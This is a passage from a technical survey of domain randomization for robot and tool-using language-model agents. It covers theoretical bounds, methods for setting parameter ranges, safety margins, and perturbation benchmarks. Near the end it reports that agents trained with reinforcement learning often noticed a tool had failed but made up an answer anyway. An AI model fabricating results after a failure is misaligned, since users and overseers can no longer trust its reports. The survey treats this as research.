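If some environments are almost identical, an episode may be too short to tell them apart. The comparison policy then starts by acting optimally for the candidate environment with the highest achievable reward. Once the observed transitions differ from that candidate's predictions by more than chance would explain, the policy switches to the candidate with the next highest reward.

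A rough calculation shows why the loss is of order √H. Over H steps, chance alone shifts the total reward by about √H. If the wrong policy loses less than about 1/√H per step, the loss is hard to distinguish from bad luck, and over the whole episode it can add up to about H × 1/√H = √H.

Chen and colleagues prove that for any policy, there is a set of M environments, and a choice of which one is real, that makes the gap at least of order √(DMH). Ignoring logarithms, the upper bound for finite sets grows at the same rate in H as this lower bound but is larger by a factor of M√D.

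The average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, but the bounds are not very informative for episodes of ordinary length. With D = 10, M = 10 and a constant factor of 1, the bound for any M environments falls below H, the largest possible gap, only after about 1.7 million steps, or more than nine hours at 50 steps per second.

Most simulators have continuous parameters, so the set of environments is infinite and the chance of drawing the real system exactly is zero. The bound for infinite sets therefore divides by ν(ε), the probability of drawing an environment within distance ε of the real one. L measures how quickly the trained policy's return changes with that distance, and d and N measure how complex the set is.

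Suppose the simulator draws a friction coefficient uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5, the true value is 1.0, and "near" means within 0.01. Then ν(ε) is 0.02, and dividing by it multiplies the first term by 50. With three such independent parameters, the multiplier is 125,000. However, the definition of distance is flexible, so values far from the true one can still count as near if the parameter barely affects the policy's return.

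### When the gap grows in proportion to H

Memory does not help if the information comes too late. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the agent has to choose one of M doors at the start. One door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the others lead to no reward, and the agent cannot go back. The correct door depends on the environment, and the agent gets no information about it before choosing. A random choice is wrong with probability 1 − 1/M, so with 10 doors and 1,000 steps it earns about 900 points less on average than the correct door would.

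This example violates the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other. Real machines often violate it too. A robot that falls may be unable to get up, and Xu and Tran's cart could not repair its own wheels. The bounds apply best to tasks in which a mistake, such as moving an arm to the wrong position, only delays the machine.

In another example from the same paper, mistakes are reversible but the set of environments is large. At each step the agent chooses between a safe action, which always earns 0.5, and a risky one, which earns 1 in one environment and between 0 and 0.25 in all the others. There are M = 4H + 5 environments, where H is the number of steps in an episode, so a 100-step episode has 405.

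If the rewards have no noise, trying the risky action once shows whether it is worth taking. But trying it loses more than 0.25 points in each of 404 environments, more than 101 points in total, and gains at most 50 in the remaining one. The policy with the best average return therefore never tries it, and loses 50 points out of 100 if the remaining environment is the real one.

A policy that ran the test would lose less than 0.5 points in any environment. The reduction lemma still applies, but with C = 0.5 and M = 405 it allows a gap of about 200, which is more than an episode is worth. Maximizing the minimum return doesn't help either, because the test lowers the return in the worst environments. Minimizing the largest gap would produce a policy that runs the test, because that objective compares the policy's return in each environment with the best return achievable there.

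### Other limits of the guarantee

Xu and Tran note that all the bounds they know of for randomized training require a finite set of actions. This looks like a serious restriction, because a motor voltage is continuous. An engineer could round the voltages and positions to a grid. The bound for any M environments does not explicitly include the number of states or actions, but D can grow as the grid gets finer, because reaching one exact cell takes longer.

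A small gap in return also doesn't imply safety. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example with two actions in which every simulated environment is arbitrarily close to the real one. Whatever the distribution over simulators, training selects the action with the higher reward, and that action breaks the safety limit in the real environment. A tiny difference in transition probabilities changes the expected cost only slightly, but that can be enough to push the cost over a fixed limit.

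If the real system is far from every sampled environment, none of the bounds applies, and a policy might do better to stop than to continue. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study this option for imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert. Their method keeps several policies that all agree with the expert's recorded actions in the training environment. It follows one and stops as soon as any other would act differently.

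Goel and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the policy rarely stops in the training environment and does nearly as well as the expert in the test environment until it stops. This holds however the test dynamics differ from the training dynamics. The method also needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the test environment, so it is not zero-shot. It also requires a safe way to stop, which a drone in mid-air may not have.

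### Whether training finds the best policy

The assumption that training finds the best policy is easiest to examine in linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus noise. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, begin with a state that is a single number x and follows

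x_next = a x + u

where u is the command and a is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, x grows by 10% per step. A controller without memory sets u = kx, which multiplies x by a + k at each step. To keep x from growing, a + k has to lie between −1 and 1. That requires k to be between −2.1 and −0.1 if a is 1.1, and between 0.1 and 2.1 if a is −1.1. No k does both.

Setting u to −0.21 times the previous state works for both systems, so the controller doesn't need to find out which one it is in. Without control, x grows by a factor of 1.1² = 1.21 over two steps whatever the sign of a, so a correction based on the earlier state can remove the same excess in either case. With this correction, x shrinks by about 15% per step in the long run.

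Reversed steering is harder. In another example from the paper, the command u moves the state x by 1.1u in one system and −1.1u in the other, and no linear controller, with or without memory, stabilizes both. If x stays at 1 for a while, a linear controller's command settles at a fixed value, which pushes x towards zero in one system and away from it in the other. To stabilize both systems, a controller has to compare its past commands with the movements they caused and flip the sign if necessary, which is not a linear operation. A neural network with memory can do this in principle.

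Fujinami and colleagues prove that gradient-based training finds the linear controller of a fixed memory length with the lowest average cost over the sampled systems. The proof requires the systems to be close together and the starting controller to stabilize all of them at no more than eight times the lowest possible cost. The permitted differences shrink as the memory gets longer, even though a longer memory lets a controller cope with larger differences. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch.

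They also give a procedure that starts with a memoryless controller and adds one past state whenever training stalls. They tried it on 10 simulated pendulums with masses and lengths between 0.5 and 5. The cost fell substantially once the controller used the five most recent states, which span only a few hundredths of a second.

More flexible memory did not help in a separate test with a = 2 or −2. A controller using the five most recent states had a cost of 5.1. A more general controller, which computes its own running summary of the past, had a cost of 21.8, and its training was unstable. The comparison is not quite even because that summary was a single number, but it shows that a richer class of policies can be harder to train. For neural networks, nobody has a comparable proof that training finds the best policy.

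### Using real measurements to choose the distribution

The bounds of Chen and colleagues treat all M environments as equally likely, even if the engineer has measurements of the real system. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, show what such measurements are worth for linear systems with continuous states and commands. They run N experiments with random commands, estimate the system's parameters, and calculate a region that contains the true values with high probability. They then compare three ways of designing a controller without memory:

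- Trust the estimate, and find the best controller for it.
- Randomize uniformly over the region, and minimize the average cost.
- Minimize the largest gap over the region.

One of their examples shows the danger of trusting the estimate. The true value of a is 1.05 and the estimate is 1.01. The best controller for the estimate is u = −0.0424x, because the example penalizes large commands heavily. This controller would multiply x by about 0.968 per step in the estimated system, but it multiplies x by 1.0076 in the real system, so the state grows without limit.

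Averaging over a region that includes the true value avoids this. An unstable system has infinite cost, so a controller that fails on any non-negligible part of the region has an infinite average cost. A controller therefore can't get a good average by failing on a few systems and doing well on the rest, as it can when returns have a lower limit.

The 2025 paper proves that the excess cost of randomizing over the region falls in proportion to 1/N. This is the fastest rate any method can achieve, and trusting the estimate achieves it too. The proven bound for minimizing the largest gap also falls as 1/N, but with a larger constant.

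These results hold only when N is large enough, and the theory assumes that the real system is linear and that only its parameters are unknown. The proof doesn't show that randomization needs fewer experiments than treating the estimate as exact. But in simulations of a linear system with three state variables, repeated with 500 random seeds, randomization and the other cautious method both stabilized the system with fewer experiments. Randomization later caught up with the method that treats the estimate as exact.

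Fickinger and colleagues also study nonlinear simulators. Their method fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters to recorded transitions from the real system. For any candidate distribution, the simulator gives a probability for each recorded next state, averaged over the parameter draws. The method chooses the mean and spread that make the whole set of records most likely, and the policy then trains on draws from the fitted distribution.

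As the number of records grows, the mean provably converges to the true parameters and the spread to zero. The proof requires the real system to correspond to some setting of the simulator, and the records to contain enough information to identify that setting. If a cart's motor was off in every recording, for example, the records contain no information about its strength. The method then still converges, but only to the set of distributions that predict the recorded situations equally well. The theorems don't give the number of records needed.

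The reduction lemma connects these theorems about the distribution to the policy. Suppose the fitted distribution gives the real system probability α, and some policy has a gap of at most C in every environment. By the same argument as before, α times the trained policy's gap in the real system is at most C, so this gap is at most C/α. With 100 equally likely environments, the bound is 100C. If the data raise the real system's probability to a half, the bound falls to 2C.

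### Evidence from robots

Engineers usually give a policy memory in one of three ways. The network can take in a window of recent states and actions, or it can be recurrent, updating an internal summary at every step. In teacher-student training, a teacher policy first learns with the true parameters as extra input. A student then learns to produce the same actions from the recent history alone, since a real robot can't read its own friction coefficients. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such a policy can adapt within its first real episode only if the history it needs is shorter than the episode.

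*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) provides the most detailed recent comparison. They trained one walking policy on thousands of randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels, and also randomized the robots' physical parameters. The policy's memory covers up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. They then tested the policy on simulated versions of ten commercial and research robots not used in training, with 1,000 randomized environments for each. Scores measure progress towards a goal on a scale from 0 to 1. TRON1 is a two-legged robot without ankle joints.

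| Policy | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Long memory, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Long memory, no practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Short memory, with data about the robot's body | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The long-memory policy did better than one that received a description of the robot's body but could look back only 64 steps. Most of the difference comes from three of the ten robots, including TRON1, and the two policies were nearly equal on several others. The recurrent network had the same training as the long-memory policy but did much worse, so not just any form of memory is enough.

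The policy's internal activity is consistent with it identifying the robot. This activity looked similar for four humanoids during the first second but had formed separate clusters by the fifth. The policy also controlled several real robots without further training. When the researchers locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it learned to walk on the other three legs.

Liu and colleagues also let each training episode contain several attempts, with the policy's memory carrying over from one to the next. A fall then ends only the current attempt, and the policy can use what it learned from the fall in the next one. This restores the condition that mistakes are reversible, at least in simulation, though a real robot may still need someone to pick it up. The training set was far more varied than perturbed copies of one robot, so the benefit of a long memory may be smaller with ordinary parameter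 ranges.

Two other 2025 papers support the use of memory. *VIRAL* reports that student policies for a humanoid with a camera did better with a history of observations than with only the current one, and better still with a longer history. Part of that benefit may come from inferring how fast things are moving, which a single image doesn't show, rather than from inferring hidden parameters. *RAPTOR* trained 1,000 teachers, each on a different simulated quadrotor, and then one student to imitate them all. The student flew seven simulated quadrotors that were not among the 1,000. Training took 31 minutes per teacher, about 517 hours in total, and 1.9 hours for the student.

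Teacher-student training has a weakness that matters when gathering information means giving up reward. A teacher that knows the parameters has no reason to test them, so a student that copies it doesn't learn to test them either. This does little harm with reversed steering, because any first move reveals which environment the student is in. In the example with the risky action, the teacher would take that action only in the one environment where it is beneficial, so the student would never see it taken just to gain information.

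## Choosing which quantities to perturb and how widely

Before training, an engineer has to decide which parameters to vary and over what ranges. If a range is too narrow, the real value may lie outside it. If it is too wide, much of the training is on simulated machines that could not exist or that no policy could control, and the policy becomes overcautious or learns nothing.

*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a cart on a frictionless slope. The policy has to hold the cart near the centre without being told how steep the slope is. Suppose the policy's strongest push is half the cart's weight. The downhill pull of gravity is the cart's weight times the sine of the slope angle, so no policy can hold the cart on a slope steeper than 30 degrees. If the real slope is 25 degrees, training on slopes of up to 10 degrees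 leaves it out, while training on every slope up to vertical covers it but makes two-thirds of the episodes impossible.

### How quickly useful samples become rare

If a tenth of each parameter's range is close enough to the true value to be useful, then with three independent parameters, one sample in a thousand (0.1³) is close in all three. Tiboni and colleagues vary 17 parameters for a robot arm. At the same rate, one sample in 10¹⁷ would be close in all of them, and no training run could draw that many samples. The theoretical bound that divides by the probability of sampling near the true values also grows as parameters are added, because that probability shrinks.

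Narrow ranges are also more likely to exclude at least one true value as the number of parameters grows. If each of 17 ranges has a 95% chance of containing its true value, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. Raising that to 95% requires a 99.7% chance for each range. More parameters therefore call for wider ranges, which makes samples near the true values even rarer.

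Parameters that barely affect the return don't count, so if only three of the 17 matter, the useful share is again one in a thousand. A neural network can also perform well on parameter values between the ones it trained on. But an engineer can't simply vary fewer parameters, since Queeney and Benosman got almost no benefit when they randomized the wrong one. Tiboni and colleagues mainly wanted their robot arm to handle an unknown centre of mass in the box it pushed, but they had to randomize other parameters too before the policies moved the real arm smoothly.

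Josifovski, Auddy and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Domain Randomization*, introduce the perturbations one at a time. Training starts in a simulator without randomization, then continues in stages with random delays, random joint stiffness and damping, or sensor noise. To stop the network from forgetting earlier stages, they add a penalty:

penalty = (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is one of the network's weights, θᵢ* is its value after an earlier stage, and Fᵢ estimates how strongly that weight affects the policy's actions. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. On a real robot arm that had to reach for targets and grasp a cube, this method matched or outperformed randomizing everything at once. It was also less sensitive to the order of the stages than training in sequence without the penalty.

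### Widening a range when the policy succeeds at its edge

Automatic domain randomization, which Akkaya and colleagues developed for their robot hand, sets the ranges during training:

1. Start every parameter at a single value, calibrated on the real robot.
2. In some episodes, pick one parameter at random and fix it at the lower or upper end of its range. Draw the others from their current ranges.
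3. Run the policy and record how many successes it achieves at that end.
4. After enough episodes, average the results. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.
5. In the remaining episodes, draw every parameter from its current range. Train the policy on all the episodes.

The researchers tested the method on turning a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, a dropped block or a timeout. Each policy had 500 simulated trials, drawn from the hand-set ranges, and ten on the real hand:

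| Ranges | Training time | Mean successes, simulated | Mean successes, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic | 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic | 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic | 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, larger and longer run | months | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After the same training time, the policy with automatic ranges did slightly worse than the comparison policy in simulation but about five times better on the real hand. Its ranges were also at least 1.6 times as wide on average, judging from the reported entropy. The last policy had far more training, so its better results aren't due to wider ranges alone.

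The manually chosen ranges came from an earlier project, and both the robot hand and the simulator had changed since then. A policy from that project had averaged 18.8 successes on the original setup but only 4.0 on the new one. The comparison therefore shows that the automatic method can find suitable ranges without new manual tuning, but not that careful tuning for the new hardware would have failed.

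Widening the ranges gradually also speeds up learning. When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies from scratch with fixed ranges, the policies with wider ranges took longer to learn. The run that widened its ranges automatically reached good results sooner than any of the fixed-range runs.

The method uses a lot of data to test the edges of the ranges. According to Tiboni and colleagues, these tests took half of the training time in the original version, and each result helps to adjust only one end of one range. An acceptable average at one edge also doesn't guarantee that the policy can handle several extreme values at once.

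### The widest distribution that keeps enough successes

Tiboni and colleagues use every training episode to adjust all the parameters' distributions together. Their method, DORAEMON, solves

maximize H(ν) subject to P(success) ≥ α

where ν is the distribution from which the simulator draws its parameters, and H(ν) is its entropy, which is larger when the draws are more spread out. For a uniform range, the entropy is the logarithm of the width. The engineer defines success, for instance as pushing a box to within 3 centimetres of a target, and chooses the required success rate α. Training then repeats these steps:

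1. Draw a batch of parameter sets, run one episode with each, and train the policy on the results.
2. Estimate the success rate that the policy would have under other distributions by reweighting the same episodes.
3. If the success rate under the current distribution is below α, move to the nearby distribution with the highest estimated success rate.
4. Once the estimate is at least α, choose the distribution with the highest entropy that keeps it there, without moving too far in one update.

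To see how the reweighting works, suppose 80% of episodes used moderate friction and 20% used extreme friction, and the policy succeeded in 90% of the moderate episodes and 30% of the extreme ones. Moderate successes then make up 72% of all episodes and extreme successes 6%, for an overall success rate of 78%. To estimate the rate for an equal mix, the algorithm gives each moderate episode a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each extreme one a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is 0.625 × 0.72 + 2.5 × 0.06, or 60%. If α is 0.5, the equal mix is acceptable, and the algorithm can determine this without running more episodes.

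The researchers set α to 0.5 in their main experiments. In the slope example, a uniform range could then grow to 60 degrees on either side, because half of the slopes in it would still be manageable. With α = 0.9, the range would stop growing at about 33 degrees. Some impossible episodes are acceptable because the aim is to cover all the possible ones. In the researchers' version of this problem, policies trained with different values of α all learned to hold the cart across the whole feasible range.

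The minimum return that counts as success determines how much performance the engineer gives up. On a simulated hopper, Tiboni and colleagues tried minimums of 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800. A lower minimum let the parameters vary more widely, but the policy's median return fell towards that minimum. The engineer still has to choose the minimum, but no longer has to choose 17 ranges.

The box-pushing policies were then tested on a real arm, with 30 trials per method. One rival method, published in 2020, adjusts a Gaussian distribution to maximize the policy's performance on a fixed reference range.

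| Training distribution | Success, simulated | Success, real | Mean distance from target, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed parameters | 15% | 13% | 8.1 cm |
| Fixed wide ranges | 0.02% | 0% | 23.3 cm |
| Adjusted Gaussian | 38% | 47% | 7.4 cm |
| Automatic domain randomization | 30% | 27% | 4.2 cm |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 60% | 2.7 cm |

None of the ten policies trained on the fixed wide ranges learned anything useful, so excessive randomization was worse than none. On the real arm, DORAEMON had 18 successes and the adjusted Gaussian had 14, a difference that could easily be chance. DORAEMON's lead over automatic domain randomization, which had eight successes, is more convincing.

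In six simulated tasks, DORAEMON also did better than training on the fixed wide ranges, even where its own distribution eventually became just as wide. But performance on the walker and swimmer tasks fell late in training, probably because the distribution by then included too many difficult or impossible parameter sets. The researchers therefore kept the best policy from training instead of the last one.

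### Training where the parameters make a difference

Active domain randomization, which Bhairav Mehta and colleagues published in 2020, keeps the outer ranges fixed and learns where to sample within them:

1. Set a wide range for every parameter.
2. Let a second policy, the sampler, choose parameter values within those ranges.
3. Run the task policy with the chosen values, and reward the sampler more when the task policy behaves very differently from normal.
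4. Train the task policy on these episodes, update the sampler, and repeat.

On the slope, the sampler would soon choose nearly level ground less often, because the cart behaves much as usual there. This leaves more training time for the parameter values that matter most. However, the sampler could also waste time on slopes too steep for any policy, since these change the cart's behaviour too. The engineer therefore still has to choose sensible outer ranges, which Tiboni and colleagues list as a drawback of the method.

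### Using results from the real system

If the real system is available, policies' performance on it can guide the choice of ranges. Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, treat this as two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training on a given parameter distribution. The outer problem is to find the distribution whose trained policy earns the highest return on the target system. They solve the outer problem by repeatedly testing policies on the target and shifting the distribution towards those that worked best.

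The target in these experiments was another simulator: policies trained in the DART physics engine were tested in MuJoCo. Compared with the untuned starting distribution, the optimized one raised the average return by 102% for a hopper and 80% for a walker. The smallest improvements among the five random seeds were 28% and 19%. The starting distribution used the same variance for masses, damping and gravity, so sensible variances chosen by hand might have left less room for improvement.

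SimOpt (2018) instead adjusts the distribution until simulated motion resembles recorded real motion. Vuong and colleagues object that resemblance is only a proxy for the return the engineer cares about. BayRn (2020) optimizes the real return, as Vuong and colleagues do, but uses Bayesian optimization. It fits a statistical model to the returns measured so far and uses it to pick the next distribution to try, which reduces the number of real trials.

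All three methods fall outside the single-environment setting because they use data from the target system to shape training. The method of Fickinger and colleagues does too, because it fits the distribution to recorded transitions.

### What a larger uncertainty set costs

Methods that optimize for the worst case have a similar setting, the radius (size) of the uncertainty set. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, measured its effect in a small four-agent game.

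Each agent chooses a safe or a risky action. If a fraction ρ of them take the risk, the team falls into a trap with probability (0.6 + σ)ρ, where σ is the dynamics shift. If the team avoids the trap, its reward tends to be higher when more agents took the risk. A team that takes no risk never falls into the trap, but when every agent takes the risk, a shift of σ = 0.4 raises the probability of falling in from 60% to 100%.

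The training target subtracts a penalty in proportion to the radius:

target = r + γ [ v − radius × (v_max − v_min) ]

where v is the estimated value of the next state, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values that could follow. Actions with very uneven outcomes therefore lose the most. The researchers trained policies with six radii, using three random seeds for each, and tested them without further training. The figures are mean returns, with the spread between seeds:

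| Training radius | No shift | Shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.366 ± 0.444 | 0.037 ± 0.105 |
| 0.1 | 0.349 ± 0.236 | 0.214 ± 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.338 ± 0.139 | 0.254 ± 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 0.336 ± 0.112 | 0.262 ± 0.137 |
| 0.4 | 0.334 ± 0.119 | 0.257 ± 0.140 |
| 0.5 | 0.336 ± 0.122 | 0.259 ± 0.138 |

Raising the radius from 0 to 0.2 increased the return under the large shift from 0.037 to 0.254. Without a shift, the return fell from 0.366 to between about 0.33 and 0.35 for the positive radii. That drop is much smaller than the spread between seeds, so the table alone doesn't establish it. A separate comparison with more test episodes showed a larger drop, from 0.392 to 0.338 at a radius of 0.3. In that comparison, the robust policy outperformed the ordinary one only when the shift exceeded about 0.1.

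Radii above 0.2 made no clear difference in either column. This tolerance of larger radii may be specific to the game, where the agents always have a safe action that the shift cannot affect. On the simulated ant described earlier, by contrast, a slightly larger search box could ruin the policy.

### A margin for safety limits

A policy can be unsafe even when the perturbation ranges are well chosen. Suppose training limits a robot to an average of 100 steps per episode in unsafe positions, and a policy spends 20, 40, 60 and 240 steps there on four equally likely perturbed models. The average is 90, so the policy satisfies the limit during training. If the real robot resembles the fourth model, it will exceed the limit by about 140 steps.

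*SPiDR* adds a margin based on a bound for the real cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL / (1 − γ)] × average difference in next states

L measures how quickly the expected future cost changes with the state, and the last term uses a distance between the simulated and real distributions of next states. With γ = 0.99, the factor in brackets is 99L, so a small error at every step can lead to a large error in the total cost. Since nobody knows the real next-state distribution during training, the method estimates the difference from the disagreement between randomized simulators:

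1. Run the policy in one randomized copy of the simulator.
2. At every step, give the current state and action to n other copies and record the next state that each one computes.
3. Calculate the variance of these states in each coordinate and add the variances together.
4. Multiply the sum by a constant λ, add it to the safety cost of that step, and train the policy to keep the increased total within the limit.

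If three copies give a cart's next velocity as 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the variance is 0.01. Doubling the spread, to 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, raises the variance to 0.04. Doubling the parameter ranges can therefore roughly quadruple the margin, so the engineer has to choose λ and the ranges together. In three simulated tasks, eight copies were enough to stay within the limit, and even 32 made training only slightly slower.

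On a real remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1, policies trained with ordinary randomization met the safety limits in simulation but clearly broke them on the hardware. SPiDR's policies met the limits in both settings. They also reached the car's target more successfully, because they drove more slowly and didn't overshoot. On the Go1, SPiDR completed every trial without a fall, while RAMU, which perturbs recorded transitions, completed only 12% with its default settings. Tuning RAMU for the robot might have helped, but its success on simulated robots did not automatically carry over to hardware.

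The SPiDR paper proves that a policy is safe in the real system if the margin is at least as large as the effect of the real mismatch. An engineer cannot confirm that the margin is large enough without data from the real system. If every copy omits the same physical effect, their predictions can match and still be wrong. Even so, SPiDR was the only method to stay within the limit in a simulated race-car test that included effects missing from the training simulator.

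### When a clean simulator gives better training

All these methods assume that a policy should train on the kind of variation it will meet later. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) reports cases in which agents did better after training without that variation. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might learn strokes faster indoors, away from the wind.

The researchers built simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on small grids. They varied the layouts and the movement of ghosts and paddles to make 60 variants: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. For the noisy variants, they listed every reachable state, calculated all the transition probabilities, and added random noise to them at one of two levels. They drew the noise before each game and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. With the noise, Pac-Man's ghosts could occasionally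 jump to squares they could not normally reach.

For each noisy test game, the experiment compared agents trained on that game with agents trained on the clean version. Each agent played 1,000 training games, and the results are averages over 500 agents. The learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, store a separate value for each state-action pair and update it towards a Bellman target.

The agents trained without noise often scored higher in the noisy game, at both noise levels and with both algorithms. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The effect also appeared with more natural changes, such as training in Pong against a paddle that tended to follow the ball and testing against one that moved randomly. A smaller experiment on Pac-Man, with 50 neural-network agents that each played 10,000 games, gave similar results.

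Clean training did not always produce the better agents. To find out why, the researchers compared the state-action pairs each group of agents had tried. Clean-trained agents tended to do better when both groups had tried mostly the same pairs, and worse when the groups had explored different ones. In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono gives the example of a player who practises only the forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outdoors.

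The paper also reports that the difference in exploration correlates with the advantage of agents with clean training (0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong). As defined, these positive values would mean clean training helped more when exploration differed more, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. A sign is probably reversed, so the comparison between groups is better evidence.

With unlimited experience of the noisy game, an agent could learn to play it at least as well as an agent trained elsewhere, so the effect depends on limited or imperfect learning. Noise makes each observed outcome a less reliable guide to an action's value. Training without noise avoids this problem, but it helps only if the agent still encounters the situations that matter in the test. In Ghosh and colleagues' four-agent game, agents trained without the shift were badly prepared for a trap that the shift made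 more likely. Bono and colleagues tested the benefit of training without noise only in games, not on robots.

Automatic domain randomization and DORAEMON can get some of the same benefit without giving up variation. Both start with little randomization, which makes the task easier to learn, and add more only while the policy keeps succeeding.

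## Perturbed training for tool-using language models and patient models

When a language model books flights or searches a database, its environment consists of a user's request, a list of tools (programs the model can call) and whatever those tools return. This environment has no mass or friction to vary. Real use differs from training mostly through events, such as a misspelt name or an expired password. An event has no default value with a range around it, so the engineer has to list what can go wrong and produce each failure on purpose.

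### Perturbations taken from bug reports

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, compiled a list of 22 types of perturbation. They supported each type with a bug report from software that connects language models to tools, or with a published study. In one report, two servers offered tools with the same name and the program hung indefinitely. The list has four groups:

| Group | Types | What changes | Example |
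|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | 4 | Wording of the request or the tool descriptions | "mutation" becomes "mutaiton" |
| Action | 6 | Extra tools in the list | A second tool has the right name but the wrong parameters |
| Reward | 6 | Tool names and advertised cost or speed | A tool with "Budget" in its name has a higher listed cost |
| Transition | 6 | Result of the first tool call | The tool returns a timeout error |

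Only the transition perturbations change the dynamics in the sense used so far. The "reward" label is imprecise, because the perturbations it covers change what the model reads about a tool, not the scoring rule.

The researchers used fixed rules to produce most of the decoy tools and misleading names, and other language models to write the paraphrases and typing errors. They chose an older model for the typing errors because stronger ones tended to correct the mistakes or refuse to make them. To simulate a failed tool call, the test program intercepts the tested model's first call and returns an error message. The model then gets another turn, and earns full credit if it makes a correct call. The researchers made 3,522 perturbed tasks from 199 clean ones.

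*AndroidReality* (2026) provides a similar list for agents that operate phones, with pop-ups, slow screens and actions that the phone drops.

### Training without any failed tool calls

Zhou and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with an existing method and changed only the data:

1. Replace the roughly 4,000 clean training samples with perturbed ones, drawn evenly from the 16 observation, action and reward types.
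2. Have the model generate several answers to each sample.
3. Score each answer on whether it calls the right tool with the right parameters.
4. Make answers that scored above the sample's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Each sample is a fixed text, so no tool runs during training and there is no next state to perturb. The researchers therefore used all six types of failed tool call only for testing. The table compares the result with the same model at other stages or with other data. Each gap is accuracy on clean tasks minus accuracy on perturbed ones, in percentage points.

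| Training data | Clean accuracy | Observation gap | Action gap | Reward gap | Transition gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.8% | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Clean | 63.8% | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Half perturbed | 65.8% | 4.9 | 15.2 | 36.4 | 23.2 |
| All perturbed | 64.3% | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Training on perturbed samples did not reduce clean accuracy. Compared with clean training, it cut the reward gap by 11.9 points and the transition gap by 8.4, although the model had never trained on a failed tool call. The action gap stayed about the same even though six of the 16 training types were action perturbations, so including a failure in training evidently doesn't guarantee that the model learns to handle it.

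Zhou and colleagues call the smaller transition gap their most surprising finding. The starting model's gap was already 23.7 points, which suggests a more modest interpretation. Clean training widened the gap, and perturbed training mostly prevented that. After a failed call, the starting model was 37.1% accurate, the clean-trained model 32.3%, and the model trained entirely on perturbed samples 41.2%. The last figure is still four points above the starting model's, though the estimate is uncertain because all these tests reuse the same 199 tasks.

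The improvement came from the model making a second call more often after the first one failed. Out of 1,194 tests with a failed call, the model trained without perturbations made no second call in 380 and a wrong one in 428. With perturbed training, the number of tests with no second call fell to about 240, while the number with a wrong one rose to 462.

Retrying isn't always right, however. One error message reports that the credentials are invalid or expired, and the benchmark gives full credit for repeating the correct call, even though a real service would probably reject it again. A robot's reward for walking forward applies whatever the robot weighs, but a designer who simulates tool failures also has to decide the correct response to each one.

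### How far the protection spreads

Zhou and colleagues also trained a model on only observation and action perturbations, then tested it on misleading costs and names. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after clean training. Including reward perturbations in a training set of the same size raised accuracy to 30.3%. Training on only observation and action perturbations provided a little over a third of this improvement over clean training.

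Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, compared the effects of different perturbations in more detail. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example solutions, instead of reinforcement learning. Their four tests were:

- Forbidden tool: the description of a familiar tool says not to use it.
- Redirected call: an error message names a replacement tool.
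- Reversed order: the documentation reverses the order in which two tools must run.
- Dead end: a necessary tool fails permanently, and the model should say that it cannot do the task.

The first three results columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an unperturbed test. The last column gives the share of dead ends in which the model correctly refused.

| Perturbations in training | Forbidden tool | Redirected call | Reversed order | Dead end |
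|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected tool results | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Permanent failures | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tool names and descriptions | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Training on each kind of perturbation mainly reduced similar failures. A model that had learned to recover from unexpected results still almost never refused an impossible task. Lv and colleagues found a related problem in agents trained with reinforcement learning, which often recognized that a tool had failed but made up an answer anyway. They attribute this to rewards designed as if every task had a solution. Training an agent to be more persistent could make this worse unless the perturbations also include cases in which it should stop.

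### Noise during longer tasks

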